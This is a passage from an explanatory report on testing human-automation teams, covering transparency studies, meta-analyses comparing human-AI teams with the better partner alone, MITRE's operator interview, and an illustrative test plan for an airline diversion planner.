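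Explaining a decision aid before the task may work better than attaching a confidence figure to each recommendation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a ship-steering task in which the aid gave the right direction in 87.5 per cent of the cases that needed a turn. The researchers told 72 students beforehand that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the rules for avoiding collisions. The students followed its advice more than people in an earlier study had, and performed better. But the researchers had also changed the aid to take those rules into account, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanation alone. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence brought no benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found no benefit from showing confidence, but transparency about the aid's reasoning improved every outcome the researchers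 measured.

### Nuclear control rooms and why results differ

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the results of three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) ran with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the displays showed what automatic equipment was doing, with some of this information beside each component's symbol. The second also tested spoken messages. Operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the task less complex. Their rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

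In the third experiment, an automatic agent started up the whole plant from cold, and separate screens showed its past and current activities. Awareness, workload and success at the task were no better than without those screens. Operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of its information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the new screens drew attention away from the plant, and that operators could not monitor the plant and the agent at once. Either explanation is plausible, but the experiment differed from the first two in both the kind of automation and the position of the information, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

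The possible distraction is another reason to put a diversion planner's explanation on the map that pilots already use. Format may matter as much as position. *Transparent Automated Advice* attributes its participants' faster decisions to the use of icons and graphs, whereas other studies had used text. Patton and colleagues showed participants the reasons as text below the moving ships. Participants paused longer when the first reason appeared, so they probably read it, but they were also trying to remember how six ships had moved and may have had no attention left to use it.

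Researchers also use the same label for different things. "High transparency" meant showing uncertainty in Mercado's experiment, predicted outcomes in Selkowitz's and the age of a report in Wright's, so we learn little about any of them by averaging their results. A designer will learn more from the experiment whose task and added information resemble those of the planned system than from a general conclusion about transparency.

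### The team against the better of person or machine

Most of these experiments compare one display with another. Few test whether the operator and the system together do better than the better of the two alone. In Patton and colleagues' experiment, people identified the hostile ship in 75 per cent of rounds with the aid, about 25 points more than without it, but the aid alone was right 87 per cent of the time. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives another example, in which people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

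In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that made this comparison. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results:

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
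| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

People seem to improve a team's performance when they are better at the task than the system, and to reduce it when they are worse. Performance fell in decision tasks and rose in content creation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

The loss has reappeared in newer work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than the person alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison could use only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the other experiments had never tested the AI by itself.

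Explanations were associated with a larger gain over the person alone. Dividing the task between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. The studies differed in many other ways, so these associations can guide further tests but don't establish a cause. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis excluded rule-based decision aids, so it would have left out a planner like NASA's.

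If the operator and machine together do worse than the machine alone, that is not necessarily a reason to remove the operator. Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and the operator may prevent the rare one that kills people. A test can also be unfair to operators if it gives them no information that the machine lacks. The pilot who knows about the medical crew in Denver has an advantage, but it will appear in the results only if the test includes such cases and the planner lets the pilot use that knowledge.

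### The MITRE evaluation interview

Performance figures can show that pilots missed an error without showing why. MITRE provides an interview, organised by the same themes as its requirements, for people who have used a system. The interviewer explains each theme with an example, then asks the operator to rate the system high, medium or low on that theme and to say what it does well and what should improve. At the end, the operator picks the three themes that matter most for the system.

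MITRE tried the method in July 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling many uncrewed vehicles that research laboratories of the US armed services and allied countries had developed and used. The questions were first given in writing. The first few answers were useful, but later ones became shorter and poorer, so MITRE recommends asking the questions aloud. An interviewer can also follow up. For example, if someone wants the available vehicles to stand out more, the interviewer can ask what that might look like.

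The pilot produced findings specific enough to act on:

| Theme | What worked | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | A progress bar said what the agent was working on, such as "retrieving routes" | Why the system had started a play by itself, and why it could not meet a user's preferences |
| Directability | Operators could quickly pause or cancel a play | An easier way to move vehicles between plays |
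| Adaptability | The system rerouted vehicles around newly restricted airspace | Help with failures: a vehicle with a broken sensor carried on until the operator noticed |

Members of the project team also answered the questions, based on watching operators use the system. The team may notice problems that operators have got used to, but it also has a stake in the result, so its answers are best kept separate from the operators' answers.

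The printable form has no questions on directability, although that theme appears in the final choice of three and in the pilot's results. This gap matters for two-way systems. Anyone using the form should add questions on it, such as when the operator last had information the system lacked and whether there was a way to enter it. An interview still can't reveal errors that nobody noticed, so it can supplement a performance test but not replace one.

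### A test plan

Suppose an airline is considering adding a table of reasons and a form for entering facts to a plain planner. It can test the planner with neither addition, with only the table, with only the form, and with both. Comparing the first two versions isolates the effect of the table. The version with both shows whether the form works better when pilots can see what they are correcting. The calculation, training time and difficulty of the cases must stay the same across versions, or the airline cannot tell what caused a difference, as with the ship-steering aid.

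Each pilot could work through 20 cases (the numbers here and in the pass levels are illustrative):

| Cases | Situation | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The planner is right | Accept |
| 3 | It is wrong, and its own display contains the clue | Reject, and name the error |
| 2 | It is wrong, and only another source, such as the weather broadcast, reveals this | Reject |
| 2 | It lacks a fact from the pilot's briefing | Enter the fact, or override the planner |
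| 1 | Its weather feed freezes | Notice, and continue without it |

Before anyone flies, experts who did not build the planner agree on the acceptable airports for each case. The airline also runs the planner alone on every case and has a separate group of pilots work without it. These two results are the benchmarks for the team.

It then writes down the pass levels:

| Measure | Pass level |
|---|---|
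| Right recommendations accepted | At least 90 per cent |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | At least 80 per cent, and no fewer than with the plain version |
| Final choice takes account of the missing fact | At least 90 per cent of cases |
| Acceptable diversions overall | More than the planner alone, and more than pilots alone |
| Time to decide | No more than 90 seconds in at least 90 per cent of cases |
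| Frozen feed noticed | Within 60 seconds, by at least 90 per cent of pilots |

The airline should set these levels before the test. With six measures and four versions, at least one version will probably improve on some measure by chance, and its supporters will find reasons why that measure was the important one. The airline should also decide beforehand which levels must be met regardless of other results, so that a gain in speed can't make up for missed errors.

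A planner that is wrong in a quarter of the test cases will keep pilots more alert than one that is wrong twice a year, so the results will probably overstate how many errors pilots would catch in service. A separate session with a long run of good advice and a single dangerous error near the end would partly address this. Each pilot can take part only once, because they would expect the error the second time.

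That makes the number of pilots important. If n pilots each face one such error and all of them catch it, the highest miss rate still consistent with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 20 pilots in a test catch an error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 60 pilots, the limit is 5 per cent. Giving 20 pilots three errors each is not equivalent to testing 60 pilots, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next. An airline that can recruit only 20 pilots should report the 14 per cent limit along with the perfect score.

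The test has to be repeated when the planner's data, calculation or display changes significantly. The new round needs new errors, because pilots talk to each other and will soon know which runway was closed.
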